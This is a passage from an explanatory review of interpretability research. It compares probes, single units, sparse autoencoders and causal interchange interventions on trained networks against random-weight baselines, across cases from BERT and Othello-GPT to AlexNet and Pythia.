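Random networks can do well on this task because an average of random token vectors still reflects which words occurred, and words like "terrible" reveal a good deal about sentiment. Surprisingly, trained BERT did not clearly outperform them, even though small probe training sets usually favor trained networks. This probe, on these sentences, therefore gives little evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may still have done so.

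The other BERT experiment probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information.

### Places on a map

The third experiment tested a more ambitious claim. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama-2 models could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They described the representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model" and argued that these were more than a collection of superficial statistics.

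The test used Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. A linear probe predicted latitude and longitude from the model's activations, averaged over the tokens of each place name. The token embeddings alone gave an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through randomized layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers exceeded this random baseline by about 25 standard deviations.

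The random networks in this experiment kept Pythia's trained token embeddings. The comparison therefore shows that the trained layers add something, but it can't show what training as a whole adds, because the embeddings already contain geographic information from the training text. If "Lyon" and "Marseille" occur near many of the same words, training gives them similar embeddings, so their vectors are similar before any layer processes them. Measuring the full effect of training would require random embeddings too. The R² would then probably fall well below 0.38, though perhaps not to zero, since place names in the same region often share pieces such as "San" or "-ville".

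In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well word associations alone could predict facts about places and people. He took 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and represented each name by the average of its static word vectors. Ridge regression on these vectors predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and the figures' years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the set of vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91.

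Barenholtz examined the source of this large gap. Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered the items poorly. A probe that placed every French town at the average position of French towns would earn a high R² on a world map, even though it would not show where each town lies within France.

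Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. Barenholtz also tried vectors learned for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate people and places that share a name. For the items that had them, these vectors predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B did, and years of death as well as Llama-2-7B did.

These results count against the claim that the probes revealed something richer than word associations, though not against the claim that language models learn geography, since the word and article vectors are themselves learned. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography in language models, compared each probe's error with its error on randomly permuted targets. That test would not have shown that word associations could explain a probe's success, because static word vectors contain real information about places and would pass it easily.

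### The board in Othello-GPT

In the experiments so far, much of the answer was available from the words themselves. The state of the board in the game Othello is much harder to read from a list of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the same color. The list shows which squares have discs, but working out their colors requires following the flips.

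In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue such lists with legal moves. The model received no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million generated games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training.

The researchers then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47 percent of the time. The table gives the error rate at each network's best layer.

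| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on generated games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training on generated games cuts the nonlinear probe's error from 25.4 to 1.7 percent, one of the clearest training effects in the probing literature. Even so, the untrained share is 48 percent, because the random network reduces error by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 45.3 for the trained network.

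That share is misleading because the task combines an easy question, whether a square is occupied, with a harder one, what color its disc is. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, so random weights can preserve it. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed colors at random would be wrong on half of the 47 percent of squares with discs, or 23.5 percent of all squares. The random network does slightly worse, so its score is consistent with having no usable information about color. Scoring only the occupied squares would probably give an untrained share close to zero.

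Training lowered the linear probe's error only from 26.7 to 20.4 percent, and Li and colleagues wrongly inferred that any representation of the board had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the color of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe on the same trained network reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.0 percent for the original labels.

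A disc's color depends on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's. If both facts are coded as +1 or −1, the color is their product, which a linear probe can't compute because it only takes weighted sums of its inputs. So a small training increment may mean only that the researchers probed for the wrong version of the concept.

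Nanda and colleagues also report a random baseline, but their linear probes on it were only 34 to 37 percent accurate, far below the 71 to 73 percent implied by Li and colleagues' error rates. Choosing each square's most likely state at that point in the game was 61.8 percent accurate. A probe that does worse than this has probably missed even the easy information, so the low figure may reflect how the probe was built or trained more than what the random network contains.

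The case for Othello-GPT includes an intervention experiment as well as probes. When Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the board information the probe detects. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

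### Truth and emotion in recent models

A single word seldom determines whether a statement is true, just as a single move seldom determines the state of an Othello board. "A salmon is a fish" is true and "a salmon is a bird" is false, but "a sparrow is a bird" is true. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes of Llama-3.1-8B could distinguish true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to, using both trained and random weights. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.50. All four types of probe scored 1.0 with trained weights, and 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58 with random weights.

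This is strong evidence that training made truth readable on this dataset. But the researchers tested the random network on only one topic and one layer, and they read each statement from its last token. In a random network, the last token may carry little usable information about the earlier words, as in the brain-score studies, so the random network's failure could be partly due to reading from that token.

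Beating a random baseline also doesn't show what the trained network learned. A probe that labels "a salmon is a fish" as true might only be detecting that "salmon" and "fish" usually go together. Negated statements help to distinguish this from detecting truth, because "a salmon is not a fish" contains the same associated words but is false. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes succeeded on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe can therefore score perfectly on affirmative statements and still fail on negated ones.

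Emotion is much easier to read from the wording. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted descriptions into ten emotions was 63.6 percent accurate at the best layer. All four of the study's comparisons scored lower. A probe with shuffled labels scored 10.6 percent, near the 10 percent expected by chance. Assigning each description to the nearest average representation scored 52.1 percent, and a probe on the model's token embeddings scored 54.5 percent. A classifier using only word counts, weighted toward rarer words, scored 54.6 percent.

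The four baselines do not include an untrained network, but the word-count classifier serves a similar purpose because it uses nothing a language model learned. It achieves 83 percent of the probe's gain over chance. Training is therefore unlikely to add much more than 9 points, unless a random network does considerably worse than counting words. A reader who saw only the shuffled-label control would credit the model with 53 points.

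Researchers sometimes try to block this shortcut by keeping the emotion's name out of the text. When Sofroniew and colleagues built their 171 emotion vectors, they told the model that wrote the stories never to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. But a story about grief still uses other words associated with grief. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another group had generated with the same instructions. On held-out topics, the vectors distinguished each emotion from the other 11 with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

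The original stories were not available, so this tests the method and does not reanalyze the Claude results. It also does not address the steering experiments. But it shows that removing a concept's name from a text is a poor substitute for a baseline that measures how much the remaining words reveal about the concept.

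## Single units and sparse features that look like concepts

A probe combines many activations, so some of its success comes from the fitting. Researchers can avoid fitting by looking for a concept in a single unit, meaning one activation, much as neuroscientists look for single neurons that respond to faces. But a large network has many thousands of units to search, and some respond as if they encoded a concept even when the weights are random.

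### Face units in a random AlexNet

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and recorded the responses of its last convolutional layer, which has 43,264 units (256 filters at 169 positions). They showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, in grayscale images with similar brightness, contrast, size and position. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any other class. The threshold was P < 0.001 on a rank-sum test, with 200 images per class and no correction for the number of units. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units met this criterion, or 0.58 percent of the layer. Almost no units in the first two layers met it.

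Sampling noise can't produce that many. If the units' responses had nothing to do with the class of image, at most about 1 in 2,000 would pass, which is 22 units. But the preferences are still accidental, because each unit computes a random function of the image. Faces share a layout that chairs and flowers lack, and some of the 43,264 random functions will happen to give larger values for that layout. With 200 images per class, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough to pass. Testing on new images would expose preferences that came from sampling noise, but not these, because the weights stay fixed and a unit that happens to prefer faces will go on preferring them.

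The preference was stable across the controls. The selected units also responded more to four sets of faces that were not used to select them. They responded less to scrambled faces, although this control is weak because the selection test apparently already required it. They also responded less to "texforms", which are a better control because they keep a face's texture but destroy its arrangement. A classifier given the response of one face-selective unit detected held-out faces better than chance, while a classifier given the response of a nonselective unit did not. Changing the spread of the random weights made little difference to the result. An early conference version, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), found face units after randomly permuting the weights.

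These units are face-selective by the usual definition in neuroscience, but there is little evidence that faces are special. Among the units that Baek and colleagues analyzed in detail, 465 were selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. They also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images formed tighter clusters in the layer's responses tended to have more selective units (r = 0.59), so the number of units partly reflects how much the images in a class look alike.

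Researchers compared untrained networks with networks trained on three versions of ImageNet and found that training reduced the number of face units, even when the training images included faces.

| Training images | Face-selective units | Strength of selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | – |
| ImageNet with recognizable faces removed | 2,452 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
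| ImageNet plus a class of faces | 3,585 | Higher |

(Strength is the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to other images, divided by their pooled standard deviation.)

The untrained networks had more face-selective units than any trained one. But the networks trained with a class of faces were better at detecting faces, so the number of units is a poor measure of what a network can do. The added faces came from the study's own image set, so the improvement may be smaller with unfamiliar faces. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens strongly tuned units and prunes weakly tuned ones, and that experience might refine a similar innate template in young animals.

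### Number units and how many images to use

The same research group reported a similar result for number in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021). According to a summary published by their university, KAIST, the researchers concluded that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the "statistical complexity" of layered random wiring without learning.

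An earlier dispute shows how much such findings can depend on the test. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported number-selective units in a network trained only to recognize objects. They showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three styles, which varied the size, density and shape of the dots. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and showed no significant effect of style, either alone or in combination with number. Of 37,632 units, 9.6 percent met both criteria.

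Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 percent of its units passed. The averaged response curves of these units also resembled those of neurons in monkeys. Zhang and Wu then increased the number of images for each combination of number and style from the original seven. With 20, only about 2 percent of the trained network's units passed, and with 80, none did. The untrained network's percentage also fell rapidly. They conclude that the number units were a product of testing with too few images.

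That conclusion seems right, but false positives on the first condition can't be the main reason, because noise alone would satisfy that condition in only 1 percent of units. The second condition is a more likely explanation, because it requires a result that is *not* significant, and such results are easy to get with little data. With seven images, a unit that responds to both the number of dots and their size can pass because the effect of size is too small to detect. With 80 images, the effect is detectable and the unit fails. If this explanation is right, many units in both networks respond to number, but few or none respond to number alone.

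For comparison, Zhang and Wu trained a network to report the number of dots. About 60 percent of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. But when they made the dots vary 50 percent more in size than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 percent. A network can therefore have many units that pass the test without having an abstract concept of number.

Training also changes which numbers the units respond to most. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that units in an untrained network mostly preferred numbers at the extremes, and a third of them preferred an empty image. A unit that prefers the largest or smallest number may only be responding to how much is in the picture. After training on object recognition, more units preferred numbers in the middle of the range, as neurons in the brain do.

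It is also unclear whether number units present before training contribute to what a network later learns. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network, modeled on parts of the visual and parietal cortex, that learned to judge quantity. Learning greatly reorganized its units' preferences, and removing units showed that those selective for number before training were not critical to its later representations of number. This counts against the idea that training refines a template present in the random weights, at least for number in this network.

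### How a sparse autoencoder works

In language models, single units usually respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction in activation space. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. For an activation vector x, it computes

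h = f(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d h + b_d,

where h is a much longer list of numbers called latents, f sets most of them to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping h sparse, either by adding a penalty on the size of the latents or by keeping only the k largest. Each latent has two sets of weights. Its encoder weights determine which inputs activate it, and its decoder weights are the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

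An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to examine, so researchers show a language model passages that strongly activate a latent and ask for a short explanation, such as "words for family members". They then score the explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

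This procedure does not check what the network learned. A latent that activates on every occurrence of "papers" and nowhere else is very easy to explain and would get an excellent score.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained network, three random versions and a control.

| Version | Token embeddings | Layers |
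|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Randomized throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As initialized | As initialized |
| Noise control | New random vector at each occurrence | Trained |

For the two randomized versions, Heap and colleagues drew the values in each table of weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained table. Step 0 is the original untrained network. For their main experiments, they trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations and 32 latents active at a time. They scored 100 latents per SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

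For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained network than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed its input. The gap in interpretability scores was wider for the smallest models. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens, or varying their size and sparsity, did not change the overall pattern.

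The noise control keeps the trained layers but gives "papers" a new vector at every occurrence, and the trained layers alone are not enough to produce explainable latents. In the random versions, "papers" has the same vector every time it occurs, and an SAE can find a latent for it. The high scores therefore seem to depend heavily on a consistent input.

The scores are also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with twice as many latents as activations and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores were similar.

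### Token entropy

Latents from the random and trained networks look quite different. In a random network, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on "trainers", whether the word meant people who teach or running shoes. A latent from the trained network was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development agencies.

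Heap and colleagues measure this difference with token entropy. They take the passages that activate a latent most and calculate the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits. If its activation were spread equally across four tokens, the entropy would be 2 bits, and across sixteen tokens, 4 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones, so it distinguishes the two kinds of network, which the interpretability scores do not.

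The noise control had the highest entropy, and its latents were active on scattered tokens with nothing in common, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had worse explanations. Only the trained network had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activity well, which makes those latents the best candidates for learned concepts.

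The measure can also miss some kinds of learning. A latent that is active on "trainers" only when the word means shoes has an entropy of zero, even though it uses context to distinguish that meaning from the other. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say that entropy does not measure abstraction directly.

### Why sparse structure survives random layers

Heap and colleagues consider two possible reasons a random network would have sparse features. The input may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create such structure.

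The first possibility is easy to show for a layer without a nonlinearity. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features, mostly zero, and each column of D is the direction for one feature. Multiplying by any table of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The features z are unchanged and still sparse, but their directions are now the columns of WD instead of D. An SAE can be trained on the output to find the new directions, just as one could have been trained to find the old ones. In language, z could simply record which token is present.

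Real layers have nonlinearities, so the researchers tested small random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They generated data from 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and confirmed that an SAE could recover the features almost perfectly from the data itself. For comparison, they used normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The SAEs reconstructed the sparse data with far less activity than the noise.

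That difference nearly disappeared after both kinds of data had passed through a random network, because the output was fairly sparse even when the input was noise. GloVe word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. This supports the second possibility, that random layers make their inputs look sparser than they were. If so, a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that the network stores concepts in superposition. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full-sized transformers.

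### Tests with labeled concepts

Interpretability scores only require that *some* explanation fits a latent. A harder test is to choose the concept in advance. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, does this with sparse probing. For a labeled property, such as a person's profession or the language of a document, it finds the latent whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. It then fits a classifier to that latent alone.

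A comparison prompted by the work of Heap and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on a single layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia before and after the model itself was trained. SAEs from the trained network did significantly better on most measures, especially sparse probing. Those from the random network did about as well as reading the network's activations directly, or worse. The trained network's lead in automated interpretability was slight, which agrees with Heap and colleagues even though this test used detection instead of fuzzing.

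Ordinary probes on all the activations, with no SAE, were 94 percent accurate for the trained network and 84 percent for the random one. If chance is 50 percent, the random network achieved 77 percent of the trained network's gain over chance. The random network therefore kept much of the information needed for these tasks, but the SAE did not gather it into single latents. This fits the earlier evidence that training often makes information easier to read instead of adding it.

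The random network scored better on one measure, which tests whether removing the latents most relevant to one concept worsens only the probe for that concept. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the measure depends on changes in probe accuracy, and probes on the random network were less accurate to begin with.

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which trained networks also did clearly better than random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automated interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the wider gap in the smallest Pythia models, though it doesn't explain why the gap narrows with size. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained board-game models than from random ones.

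Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts correspond more closely to input tokens in language than in board games. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own tokens, so a latent for those tokens is close to a latent for the concept. A knight fork in chess, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, has no token and may not be rare. A random network that preserves the tokens therefore preserves something that looks like a concept in language but not in chess. The Othello results fit this explanation, since random weights preserved information about which squares were occupied but apparently not about the color of the discs.

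### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model trained and randomizes part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Unlike an untrained network, this baseline tests whether a result depends on what the SAE learned. A high score from the partly randomized SAE is not evidence that the language model failed to learn a concept, because the model's activations still reflect all its training.

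The first of three baselines fixes every latent's decoder direction at a random value. The second, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder weights at random values, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The table shows results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

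| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

(The causal editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others, such as its language, alone.)

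The abstract says that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but the probing score it cites is from the random decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across both language models and all the baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Still, the gaps are small given how much of the baselines is fixed at random. The random decoder, for example, keeps 87 percent of the trained SAE's gain in probing accuracy over chance (0.50).

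Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of this to dictionary size. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing selects the best match. The search for face units in a random AlexNet works much the same way.

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. These similar scores are weaker evidence against trained SAEs than they appear, because the encoder determines when a latent is active, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. The decoder constraint also leaves considerable room for learning, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered probing accuracy only from 0.659 to 0.637. The random encoder is the better control for interpretability,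 and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

A separate experiment used simulated activations, whose true features are known. The researchers packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions do not match the underlying features. TopK's advantage did not extend to Gemma's activations, where its partly random versions were again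 competitive with the fully trained one.

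## Causal tests applied to random networks

Probes, face units and sparse latents can show that a network's activity carries a concept, but not that the network uses it. To test this, researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes as expected. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) mentions an early example, a 2020 study that traced gender bias through the layers of a transformer.

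*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) illustrates how much ordinary testing can miss. Its networks received images of handwritten digits, one of which indicates where to find the answer. Accuracy on held-out images could not show what information a network was using. The intended explanation of how the networks worked gave the wrong prediction for 52 percent of the interventions that changed at most two internal variables.

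### Swapping one internal value

An interchange intervention tests whether a network works like a particular algorithm. Suppose the input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the items in the left pair match, does the same for the right pair, and then compares the two results.

If the base input is AABC and the source is DEFF, the answer to both is "no", because only the left pair matches in AABC and only the right pair matches in DEFF. If the algorithm then runs on AABC again, but with its result for the left pair replaced by the left pair's result from DEFF, neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes".

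To test a network, researchers run it on both inputs. From the source run, they take the activations that they think store the left-pair result, copy them into the base run, and compute the later layers from there. If the network works like the algorithm, it should output "yes", even though it outputs "no" for each input on its own. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

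The difficulty is knowing which activations to copy, since a single result may be spread across many of them. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns where to look. It uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into a new list of the same length. Researchers swap some of the numbers in the new list and then convert it back:

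h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source))).

Training keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts only φ, so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original method φ is a rotation, which makes each number in the new list a weighted sum of activations.

Researchers use the method to support claims about concepts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for instance, applies it to the claim that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

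### Random networks that pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that a high IIA means very little if φ can be any invertible function. They prove that some φ will then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, as they almost certainly do in a random transformer.
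- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

An untrained network does not meet the last assumption, so the theorem does not cover it, and Sutter and colleagues tested untrained networks by experiment. On the four-item matching task, they used a small network with three layers of 16 units and tried both rotations and more flexible maps (small invertible neural networks). With the flexible maps, IIA for the trained network was nearly perfect at every layer. With random weights, IIA still exceeded 80 percent in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The untrained share of the trained network's above-chance IIA is therefore over 60 percent.

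The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If a swap changes that variable, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben". Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of four sizes, and only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible map, IIA was perfect for the random versions of all four. It was lower for the trained versions of the two smallest, so the untrained share for those two is above 100 percent.

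They also measured IIA throughout training for the largest of the four models. With an eight-layer map, IIA was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. With one- or two-layer maps, it became perfect only later in training. With rotations, it came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to improve around step 3,000.

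### How the map can do the work

The proof shows how a network could pass without implementing the algorithm. It uses a φ for which any single number in the new list identifies the input. After a swap, some numbers identify the base and the others identify the source. No real input produces such a mixture, so φ⁻¹ can turn it into almost any activations without affecting how the network handles real inputs. The mixture also contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. For a mixture of AABC and DEFF, φ⁻¹ can therefore return activations that make the later layers output "yes".

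In this construction the map carries out the algorithm. The network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce each answer, and random weights can be enough for both. The assumption that the network solves the task matters only when nothing is swapped, because φ⁻¹ then undoes φ and the network gives its own answer. IIA measures accuracy on the swaps, so even a network that can't do the task could get a perfect score. Probes have a similar problem when a flexible readout does much of the computation.

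Maps trained from examples are more limited than the ones in the proof. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the first of the four items and does everything else afterwards. The theorem allows a perfect map for this algorithm, but IIA stayed around 50 percent even for the trained network. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, IIA exceeded 99 percent on those same examples, which looks like memorization.

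The language-model maps were trained on much more data, with two passes through a million interventions. For the smallest random Pythia model, the map's error stayed flat for about 2,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. This looks more like a network learning a task than finding something already in the model.

### Many explanations for one network

Flexible maps also make it hard to tell which algorithm a trained network uses. Let P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs of items matches. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always gives the same answer as "Q and (P or R)", but the two have different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm and another to store those of the second. With rotations, IIA was essentially perfect for the algorithm each network had learned and only about 75 and 65 percent for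 the other one. With flexible maps, IIA was almost perfect for both algorithms on both networks.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found that explanations were not unique even for networks small enough to study exhaustively. Several algorithms could fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that random networks also had many incompatible explanations. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct, unless researchers have looked for other explanations and ruled them out.

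*The Dead Salmons* attributes much of the trouble with causal methods to overdetermination, which occurs when several pathways in a network are each enough to produce the same behavior. Suppose two units both switch on whenever the answer is "yes", and either is enough to produce that answer. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

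### Restricting the map

A common defense of interchange interventions is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they are much less able to perform the network's computation themselves. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also seemed nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues relabeled the discs as "mine" and "yours".

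Tests with restricted maps can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used rotations to look for the carry in addition problems, in two versions of a language model with different post-training. The researchers trained each map on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested it on 64 others. Swapping the supposed carry produced the exact predicted answer for one test pair (1.6 percent) in one version and eight (12.5 percent) in the other. The models may still carry when they add, because the search may have needed more data or a different kind of map.

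Allowing only linear maps, however, assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, so a test that depends on this restriction can't also establish that they do. Sutter and colleagues found it intuitive to favor linear maps, because the scores from those maps followed the model's ability, but they could not give a formal reason for the preference.

Linear maps can also create false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unit added to a language model. The unit records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Suppose its activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The model also has a direction whose value controls whether the next verb is "is" (negative) or "are" (positive). That value is −1 for both words because both are singular.

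A swap along a line at 45 degrees to both the gender and number directions adds half the difference in gender activation to the number direction. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, this raises the number value by 3, from −1 to 2, and the model produces "are". The reverse swap lowers the value from −1 to −4, and the verb remains "is". For pairs that differ in gender, the test therefore suggests that women take plural verbs, although the added unit has no effect on the model's behavior.

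*Parasite Features* reports that such false matches also occur in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition that use linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that passing the interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

### New inputs and ordinary behavior

Testing on new inputs helps distinguish trained networks from random ones if the inputs are different enough. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random version of the largest model. For the trained version, a flexible map still worked perfectly and a rotation did fairly well. With random weights, the map had probably learned which activations went with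 each name, which didn't help with new names. The result covers one task and one model size, so testing on new inputs may not always separate trained networks from random ones.

Researchers can also check what the network does without any intervention. An untrained language model can't complete the sentence about Anna and Ben, so a near-perfect IIA means the map has supplied an ability the network lacks. The same applies to the two small Pythia models that never learned the task. IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy even with linear maps, so this check is useful for them too.

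The evidence is stronger if researchers find a direction without using the behavior they later test. Nanda and colleagues fitted their Othello-GPT probe to the board, not to the model's moves, and then used the probe's directions to change those moves. The experiment would make no sense on an untrained network, which never learned to make legal moves. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly built their emotion vectors from stories, not from the preferences they later shifted. Adding a vector to an untrained model would change its output too, but that model has no sensible preferences to shift.

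Experiments like these can support claims that a model uses a concept. They only partly support claims that it learned the concept, because the competent behavior must have come from training but the representation might not have. Random layers already preserve information about which words are in a sentence, and training may only have adjusted later layers to use it. An intervention on the trained model could succeed whether or not training created the representation, so researchers still need to compare the representation before and after training.

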